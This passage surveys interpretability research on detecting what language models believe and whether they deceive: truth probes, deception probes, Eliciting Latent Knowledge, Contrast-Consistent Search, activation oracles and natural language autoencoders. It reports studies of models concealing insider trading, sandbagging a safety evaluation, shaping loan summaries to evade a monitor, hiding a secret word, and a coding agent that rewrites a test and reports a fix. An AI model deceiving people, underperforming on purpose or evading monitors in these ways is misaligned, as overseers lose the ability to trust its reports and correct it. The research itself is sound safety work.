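Labels based on real-world facts can stand in for a model's beliefs only if the model has learned those facts. For Llama 2, the classifier's accuracy was 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements, and Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the training text contained less about elements. One of their false statements puts indium in the lanthanide group. If a model hasn't learned where indium belongs, that example gives the classifier no information about how the model represents a falsehood.

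The classifier did worse on sentences that OPT had generated. Three people fact-checked 245 of them. The classifier's best accuracy was 64%, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell reset the threshold using some of the generated sentences.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found a more basic failure. The classifier does not generalize from affirmative statements to negated ones. Its training set contained only affirmative statements, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out. A small example shows how that could matter. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the things mentioned belong together, as Paris and France do, and −2 if they don't. "Paris is in France" gives (1, 2) and "Paris is in Japan" gives (−1, −2). A probe that subtracts the false average from the true one learns the direction (2,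 4). "Paris is not in Japan" is true and gives (1, −2), but its score is 2 − 8 = −6, so the probe classifies it as false.

The probe in this example fits every label in its training set. If the engineers add negated statements, the averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the number for whether things belong together no longer affects the probe. But this fix works only if they have thought of negation, and there may be other differences they haven't thought of. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same kind of probe on statements altered in various ways, and concluded that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Researchers still use this kind of probe where an answer key exists. *LUMOS* (2026) applies it to each option of a multiple-choice question and picks the option with the highest score.

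### Probes for strategic deception

Safety researchers worry more about strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They can't look up a model's intentions the way they can look up an atomic number.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used responses to simple role-play scenarios. The team then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

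The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't measure how many deceptive responses a monitor would catch in practice, so the team also set a threshold at which 1% of ordinary chat responses triggered false alarms. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

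Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged the probe insufficient as a robust defence. Suppose a model gives a million responses and 100 of them are deceptive. The probe would flag at least 95 of those, but also about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive.

It is also unclear what the score measures. When the training labels come from instructions, a high score could mean that the model intends to mislead someone, that it is following an instruction to say false things, or that the conversation is about dishonesty. New test cases can separate these possibilities, but only if someone knows which cases are deceptive.

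### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to train or test a detector of strategic deception, so even if someone built an excellent one, nobody could currently show that it worked. All three worked at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai was also an author of the linear probe study.

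One difficulty is that things can mislead without trying to. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false, and Smith and colleagues want a detector to catch this second kind of deception. It can be hard to tell from a model's output whether it is misleading someone on purpose. They discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to write more critically about applicants from the disfavoured groups. Perhaps it was planning to fool the monitor, but it may just have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly.

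Experiments can help tell a plan from a habit. If a dog whines at the door whenever it wants to play in the garden, its owner may think it is pretending to need the toilet. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can similarly vary what a model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

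Role-play causes a different problem, because it can be unclear whether a model playing a character is lying or writing fiction. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so researchers often have to invent a fictional situation to get a lie. One scenario in the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the US President whether a store of classified documents is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. The benchmark would label this response dishonest. When the researchers asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The insider trading test is ambiguous in the same way because it casts the model as a trading bot called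 Alpha.

Researchers also tend to find out what a model believes in one context and assume it believes the same in another. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning, and it usually took strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak to change that. When the prompt only asked it to pretend to be Qwen, it dropped the role as soon as the researchers told it to stop. Smith and colleagues think the plain statement changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

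### Can researchers avoid these problems?

An obvious response is to look for lies, whether or not they are strategic. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest responses that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, takes this approach. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses it to train a separate probe for each of four open models. The study counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. To see whether the probes detect lying in general, the study also tests them on three other kinds of lie, though only one of the models has data for all three.

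This rule has the advantage of using an answer key from outside the model, but it doesn't establish what the model was doing when it gave the wrong answer. An early version of one Liars' Bench test paired a question about viruses with a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon. When Smith and colleagues gave this to Gemma 3 27B, it often chose a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so deliberately, so it probably wasn't trying to make the user believe the answer.

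Labels could also come from the chain of thought. If a model writes out a plan to deceive someone, there is little doubt about the label. But any deception that the model doesn't write down is labelled honest, and every example labelled deceptive contains words about deceiving. A probe might learn to recognise those words, in which case it would score very well on these examples but fail to detect deception that the model doesn't write down.

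Another approach is to train a belief into a model and then train it to say the opposite. Someone still has to check that the model holds the belief, which is harder if it has learned not to reveal it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) did this for 13 models, verifying their hidden beliefs in the chain of thought and showing that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. He compared four detectors: two activation probes, one detector that used the model's output probabilities, and a judge that read the chain of thought.

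Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, all four detectors did better on prompt-induced lies when the model was more capable. The two probes and the probability method did much worse on the 13 trained models. The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest responses. Part of that score is an artefact, because the verification process favoured beliefs that were readable in the chain of thought. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

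These results support the worry that a probe's success on prompted lies is weak evidence that it will detect other kinds. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes that target particular kinds of deception. But Cooney's results also show that it is hard to get labels without depending on what the model writes.

Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but a developer would need evidence of that before pausing a deployment because of an alarm. They are more hopeful about models that act in the world as well as talk. Suppose a coding agent reports that it fixed a bug, but the records show that it rewrote the test instead. The agent may not have intended to deceive anyone, but its report can at least be checked against what it did.

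They also suggest competitive games in which players sometimes benefit from lying. If two copies of a model are equally good at the game, each should win about half the time. Giving one of them a working lie detector should raise its share of wins, so the detector can be tested without labeling any statements. The game must not be too simple, though. In Werewolf, where some players are secretly werewolves, a detector could do well by identifying the werewolves without detecting lies.

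The argument is strongest against detectors of intent. A developer who wants to know whether a model is withholding an answer it knows may not need to know why it is doing so. The remaining problem is how to read what a model knows when the developer doesn't know the answer.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes this problem using an imagined AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system includes a predictor, a network that forecasts what a security camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the theft. The predictor may represent the theft internally even though the picture it forecasts looks normal.

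The owners want to ask about the diamond itself, so they train a second network, called the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions. People label the situations used as training examples after looking at the camera picture. The owners hope for a *direct translator*, which gives the answer the predictor's internal state supports. They might instead get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person looking at the picture would believe.

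The table lists eleven statements, each about a different day at the vault. On the eleventh day, a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera.

| | Statement | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The diamond is on its stand | True | True | True |
| 2 | The vault door is open | False | False | False |
| 3 | A guard is in the room | True | True | True |
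| 4 | The lights are off | False | False | False |
| 5 | The glass case is broken | False | False | False |
| 6 | A robot arm is holding the diamond | True | True | True |
| 7 | The stand is empty | True | True | True |
| 8 | The diamond is on the floor | False | False | False |
| 9 | Two people are in the room | False | False | False |
| 10 | The warning lamp is on | True | True | True |
| 11 | The diamond is on its stand | False | True | True |

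If the owners train on the first ten statements, both reporters make no errors, so which one they get depends on which is easier to learn. Adding the eleventh statement with the person's label favours the human simulator, which matches all eleven labels while the direct translator matches only ten. More labels help only if they come from a better source than the camera. If someone opens the vault and finds the diamond gone, the label changes to "false", and training favours the direct translator.

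The report considers many ways to make the direct translator more likely, such as penalising complicated reporters, and describes a conceivable case in which each one fails. These are worst-case arguments, so they don't establish that real reporters usually become human simulators. Even a linear probe could act as a human simulator despite its simplicity, because a language model learns from text by people and may already represent what people tend to believe. The probe would then only have to find that representation, which gives the same answer as the truth for "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1".

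*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without Bob could often recover the right answer when the model gave a wrong one, even for questions harder than those in the probes' training set. This is encouraging, but the researchers had introduced the errors themselves and knew every correct answer, so the result doesn't settle what a probe would detect if nobody could check the answers.

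### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels are part of the problem, researchers might try to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers run the model on the question followed by "Yes", then on the question followed by "No", and save both activations. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No", so that the answer word itself no longer separates the two groups. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text,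 training makes this loss as small as possible on average:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term gets smaller as the lower probability approaches 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. The training uses neither a label marking "cats are mammals" as true nor the answer the model would have given.

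Burns and colleagues thought that few features other than truth would fit this pattern. Changing the answer from "Yes" to "No" changes whether the text is true but not the topic of the question, for instance, so a probe that measured only topic would give both texts the same probability and have a high loss.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. Leaving out one model that had trained on most of the data, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Adding a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So CCS could still read information that the misleading context had kept out of the model's answers.

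The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two verdicts means "yes", so the evaluation used labels to decide, by choosing whichever option gave the higher accuracy. Burns and colleagues describe a way to do this without labels in principle. The more serious doubt is whether the two groups correspond to true and false at all.

### Consistency fits too many features

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can get a perfect CCS loss while tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text a probability of 0 when a question mentions a cat, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0, even though the probabilities don't depend on the right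 answers.

Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. They take any probe, choose the questions on which they want a different verdict, and replace both probabilities, p, with 1 − p on those questions. The new probe gives the verdicts they want and has the same loss, provided the loss is corrected to remove an unmotivated bias towards low probabilities. In the original version, that bias means that replacing 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02.

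The theorems show that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, using film reviews that were either positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%. Many of them separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly, while others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

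A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copied, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her view emphatically. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's attitude in general terms but never stated her answer. Almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion on the questions that her attitude affected.

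The Alice experiments raise the human simulator problem again. Alice's beliefs are as consistent as the truth, since she can't think that a review is both positive and negative. Levinstein and Herrmann similarly object that passing a consistency test doesn't show that a probe has found truth, because other properties, such as being widely believed, can pass it too. The beliefs of anyone the model might be imitating can also pass.

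In CCS's defense, real data rarely contains a feature as obvious as a random "Banana", and in the original tests the most prominent feature was often close to the truth. But then the probe's success depends on which feature happens to be prominent, and the consistency condition contributes less than it seemed to. Scott Emmons had already pointed out that principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the direction in which data varies most, is about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS on the same pairs.

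*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. In the banana experiment, this would subtract one average from the banana texts and another from the shed texts, removing the difference that distracted the probe. This can help with such distractions, but it doesn't separate what the model knows from what a character such as Alice believes. In 2026, *LUMOS* and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* both trained their probes on labelled examples.

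### Which labels can come from the world?

Facts that people can check are the clearest case. To use them as labels for what a model knows, researchers also need evidence that it knows them, and its behaviour can provide this even if they don't trust the model. A model that repeatedly gets hard questions right almost certainly has the information, whatever its motives. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence, because the model may be ignorant or may be hiding what it knows. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tries to read knowledge that a model won't reveal, and recommends using its method as one signal among others in an audit.

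A researcher can also determine the label by writing the text. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote messages in which someone shares a project and wants either appreciation or criticism. An opening such as "I'm proud of this one" or "Be blunt" sets the intention, and the words after it are the same in both versions. A probe on a small Qwen model identified the intention perfectly in phrasings it had not trained on, whereas a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. These labels don't describe the model's own intentions, but Kwon could assign them without asking the model.

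Labels can also come from outcomes. For an agent, records of the files it changed or the commands it ran can show that its report was false. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, used an answer key to label a model's answers and trained probes to predict, before the model produced its first word, whether its answer would be correct. The probes beat chance in only some settings, and often did worse when the model switched from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning. So a detector may work only under narrow conditions even when its labels don't depend on honesty.

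Honesty itself is much harder to label using evidence from outside the model. Researchers can catch a model in a lie, but if they don't, they may simply have missed it. Goldowsky-Dill's team set their detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary chat, which is reasonable if nearly all of that chat is honest. If a model deceives often and well, some of the supposed false alarms would be correct detections, and raising the threshold to remove them would make the detector miss more deception.

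When no person can answer a question, there is no reliable label for what a model knows about it. A developer who uses a probe on such a question has to assume that the probe learned to track the truth rather than what people believe. Well-known misconceptions offer a partial test of that assumption. For example, many people believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, but scientists know that this is false. On such statements, a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, should give a different answer from a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, and a reliable label exists to check them against. This works only if the simulated person shares the misconception.

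## Do tools that put activations into words read the model or guess?

An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes an activation from another model, the target, and describes it in words. It can write whole sentences about what the target represents, whereas a probe only scores a property that someone chose in advance and the Jacobian lens only lists single tokens. But language models can write something plausible about almost anything, so a description may be based on the activation, or it may be what the verbaliser would have guessed without it.

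### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

The simplest method, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), needs no training. A researcher runs the target model on some text and saves the activation at the last token. The researcher then gives a second copy of the model a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and replaces one of the copy's activations with the saved one. The text the copy writes next is the description. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that the second model can also be a different one, but researchers must then learn a mapping between the two models' activations.

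LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues published the same year, trains the second model to answer questions about activations. The training data comes from conversations in which an instruction told an assistant how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. The second model receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to give the right answer. The researchers wrote the instructions, so they know the answers without asking the target.

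Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a general question-answering tool. For three activations saved at layer 18, the oracle's prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the question marks are placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, a saved activation v is combined with the placeholder's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

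Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the oracle receives h + v/20, where both terms have length 10. The same oracle can therefore take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations.

The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were LatentQA's questions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracles predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved activations, a task that can use any text because it needs no labels. The oracles could find information that their training had never covered. When a model had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But nothing in the training teaches an oracle to express uncertainty,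 so it often gives a wrong answer as readily as a right one.

### Answering from the text

A verbaliser could score well on many tests by recovering only the text the target was processing. Li and colleagues checked this on a standard benchmark. In a typical question, the target reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency. They gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model, without any activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this copy was right 64% of the time, the same as the LatentQA method and well above Patchscopes at 38%. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy scored 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

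In real use the verbaliser doesn't see the text, but the activations may contain enough information to recover it. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. Averaged over the six categories of question, the copy again did about as well as LatentQA. A verbaliser that uses this shortcut, known as text inversion, reads the activations in a sense, but it only recovers text the investigator already has.

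Arya Jakkli and colleagues, in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), designed tests in which text inversion wouldn't help. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one with something missing. For example, one version might give the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other only its floor area. They then found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that the target, Qwen3 32B, had written while reasoning about both versions. The tokens were identical, but in one case the target lacked information it needed. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. When the problem was complete, it wrongly reported that something was missing 59% of the time.

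The activations at such a bland phrase may contain nothing about the missing information, which would explain this result. A probe that succeeded on the same activations would rule that out. Jakkli and colleagues did train a probe for another of their tests, in which the target changed its answer to suit the user but gave other reasons for it. The probe separated these cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.60 for the oracle, but they tested the probe on its own training data, so its real advantage may be smaller.

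In a third test, the oracle had to explain why the target was about to backtrack. In one case, the target had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and then wrote "Wait". The researchers rewrote the check to use the last digit, without changing the tokens that the oracle would read. The oracle's explanation changed as it should have, but the words "units digit" appeared just before those tokens. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer after an edit, it repeated a keyword from the text just before the tokens it read.

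The oracles did pass one test, and the result is hard to explain as text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" direction to the target's activations, which left its output nearly unchanged. The oracle detected the change, but a language model that read only the output did not. Oracles can therefore read some internal differences that don't show in the text, at least when a researcher has put them there. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the ICML 2026 version, treats the failures as evidence against using the released oracles as general safety tools, but as probably fixable.

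*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses text inversion as its method. Its tool reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a separate, unmodified model then answers questions about the reconstruction. An investigator can at least compare the reconstruction with the original text and see where the tool went wrong. But the tool can't answer questions that depend on something other than the text, unless the reconstruction happens to include it.

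### Natural language autoencoders

If an investigator asks whether the target thinks its user is a doctor, the verbaliser may answer yes only because the question suggested it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic that gets no question and needs no labels for what the activations contain.

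It has two components. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z, a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Both are based on the target, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. Training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

R(z) is the reconstructor's output, and the average is over many activations and the descriptions written for them. The error is easier to interpret as the fraction of variance explained:

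FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

The term h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always producing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token, and a plain copy of the target writes nonsense when given this unfamiliar input. The team therefore gave both the verbaliser and the reconstructor some initial training. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be thinking about where each text ended. The verbaliser then learned to produce Claude's summary from the target's activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were informed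 guesses about the activations. After this initial training, the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4.

The next stage uses reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each. Descriptions that lead to a smaller error get a higher reward, which makes the verbaliser more likely to write similar ones. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its warm start. This stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

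### Why a good reconstruction doesn't prove a description true

The verbaliser's description could help the reconstructor recover the activation without saying what the activation represents, much as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. This is possible because the two are trained together, so the reconstructor can adapt to whatever the verbaliser writes, and the loss doesn't compare the description with the facts.

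Zhang and Turner tested this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) by changing the summaries in the warm start. When they replaced them with entirely implausible statements, the finished autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A normal autoencoder's descriptions are much more plausible, but this experiment suggests that much of that plausibility comes from Claude's guesses and adds little to the reconstruction score.

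Chalnev independently developed a similar tool, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle from activation to text and back was working, not that the descriptions were good. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also distinguishes, in its title, between identifying an activation and explaining it. Linear probes classified the same activations better than the tool did.

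A verbaliser might hide information in its choice of words or the order of its points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. But these tests don't show that the descriptions are true, because a false statement keeps its meaning when it is reworded or translated, and the reconstructor can use that meaning just as well.

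### Confabulated details

A confabulation is a fluent description that contains details the activation or context doesn't support. To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had a smaller Claude model check the autoencoder's claims about each text. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details. For instance, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text hadn't mentioned.

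They found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, or if deleting it makes the reconstruction worse, though the deletion test is only weak evidence about any single claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also objects to using reconstruction to check individual claims, because the reconstructor may react to a reversed claim in the description more or less strongly than the target itself would.

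Anthropic's team expected more training to reduce false claims, since true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that the problem got worse as reconstruction improved. They then examined descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in them were contradicted by the text or had no support in it. Yet the same descriptions let a separate model pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

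One of their examples suggests how both can be true. A text said that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his name as "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", among others. These names are wrong, but both surnames resemble "Grizzell", which may have helped the reconstructor.

The figures of 76% to 93% probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the target. If the target is predicting a name that hasn't appeared in the text yet, a description that mentions the name has no support in the text but may be right about the activation. But these checks cover only claims that someone can compare with the text, so they don't test claims about what the target believes or intends, which matter most to a safety investigator.

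### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Interventions can test some of those claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, the autoencoder's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

The team edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

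Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added Δ, scaled to a chosen strength, to Claude's activation at the line break. Claude now wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Like the swap from spider to ant, this is good evidence, but only for the part of the description that the team edited. The description also quoted an unrelated line about painting in a white jacket, which had little effect on Δ because it was in both versions. When the team instead replaced Claude's whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme didn't change. The replacement worked on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where researchers had already located the planning.

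It's also possible that Δ just made Claude more likely to write "mouse", because the edited description contained the word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the resulting direction made Claude give odd numbers more often than a random direction did. The edit didn't name the answer, so it probably affected how Claude represented the reward. But Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce the experiment on the public version of the model.

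### Does a copy give the model's testimony?

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are a clear case of reliance on a copy. They usually start from the target itself because a copy explains the target better than another model does. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested this by training various models to explain the internal workings of various targets. A copy of the target did better than other models, even more capable ones, and explanations were more accurate when the two models were more alike. Li and colleagues also found a large difference. A copy of Llama trained to read Llama's activations answered 84% of questions about which sport an athlete plays, while Ministral, trained to read the same activations, answered 20%. On currencies, the scores were 79% and 0%.

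Starting from a copy of the target might help because two models can represent "dollar" by different directions, and a copy already uses the target's directions. If that is the reason, the benefit doesn't suggest that the tool is guessing. But a copy also shares the target's knowledge, so it could answer from that knowledge instead of reading the activations.

To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues gave the target knowledge that the verbaliser didn't have. They trained Llama on biographies of invented people, then asked a verbaliser that hadn't seen the biographies for facts such as each person's favourite food and country of origin. LatentQA got 72% of the countries right when the facts fitted the cultural associations of the names, but only 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people before training the target. After the shuffle, its answers matched the stereotypes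 better than what the target had learned. It got no answers right when the foods, countries and sports were invented.

They also tried the reverse, with a verbaliser that had learned the invented facts and a target that hadn't. The verbaliser named the right favourite food 45% of the time. There were at most ten foods to choose from, so some of the correct answers were luck, but none could have come from the target's activations.

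Activation oracles do better on a test of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues trained several target models on shuffled facts about 100 invented people, then applied oracles that had not been trained on those facts. The oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for copies without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So at least some of the answers must have come from the activations. But the fine-tuned open models could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what these models had learned.

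A copy may also avoid the same subjects as the target. Qwen3 32B refuses to discuss or lies about some subjects it has information on, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Jakkli and colleagues found that an oracle based on Qwen would discuss them. On some prompts, though, it revealed more when it was given no activations, so its answers weren't evidence of what the target's activations contained. The answers did show that oracle training had partly removed the copy's tendency to avoid these subjects, so the copy wasn't just repeating what the target would say.

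Whether this is a problem depends on what the investigator wants to know. In one audit, Anthropic initialized an autoencoder from the model under investigation, whose weights already contained the hidden information. An answer from the copy's own memory is still a useful lead on what that model has learned, but it doesn't help the investigator find out what the model was representing at a particular moment.

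A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Activation oracles* suggests that oracles may work by introspection. The injected activation would put the copy into a state like the target's, and the copy would then describe its own state. If that is right, the description is close to a self-report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an autoencoder may be honest even when its target would not be, because its reward depends on putting everything in the activation into the description. The argument is reasonable, but the reward is averaged over mostly ordinary text, so a verbaliser that left out one rarely active belief would lose very little reward.

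Training can also produce a blind spot by accident. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that oracles fine-tuned on a particular concept became bad at naming it in activations, though an oracle without the extra training could still name it. A linear probe could find the concept inside the fine-tuned oracle, so the information had reached it, but the later layers failed to turn it into the right word. The oracle was usually confident in its wrong answer.

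So a copy mostly supplies vocabulary and background knowledge, and only its training determines how candid its descriptions are. An investigator can check a surprising description by other means. A description that doesn't mention deception is much weaker evidence, because a copy could leave out the same things as the target.

### A test that guessing would fail

To separate reading from guessing, an experiment has to change the target's internal state while keeping everything that could support a guess the same. For example, researchers could train one copy of a target on the fact that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza and another on the fact that it is sushi. Both copies then process the text "My name is Maria Silva", and a verbaliser that was given neither fact describes their activations. A guess would be the same for both copies, whereas a correct reading would be "pizza" for the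 first and "sushi" for the second. If the verbaliser succeeded consistently across enough people and foods, luck could not explain the result.

Li and colleagues propose a version that needs no invented people. Researchers would collect questions that the target and the verbaliser answer differently, then see whether the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar check to a different kind of tool, which ranks a fixed list of candidate concepts, by testing whether the ranking changes when one activation replaces another.

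Researchers also need to know how often a verbaliser gives a particular answer when that answer is wrong. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models that had each learned to conceal a different word. For one group of models, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that were concealing some other word. Finding "book" in the description of the model that was concealing it was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed. Running the verbaliser without any activation, as Jakkli and colleagues recommend, can expose a similar bias.

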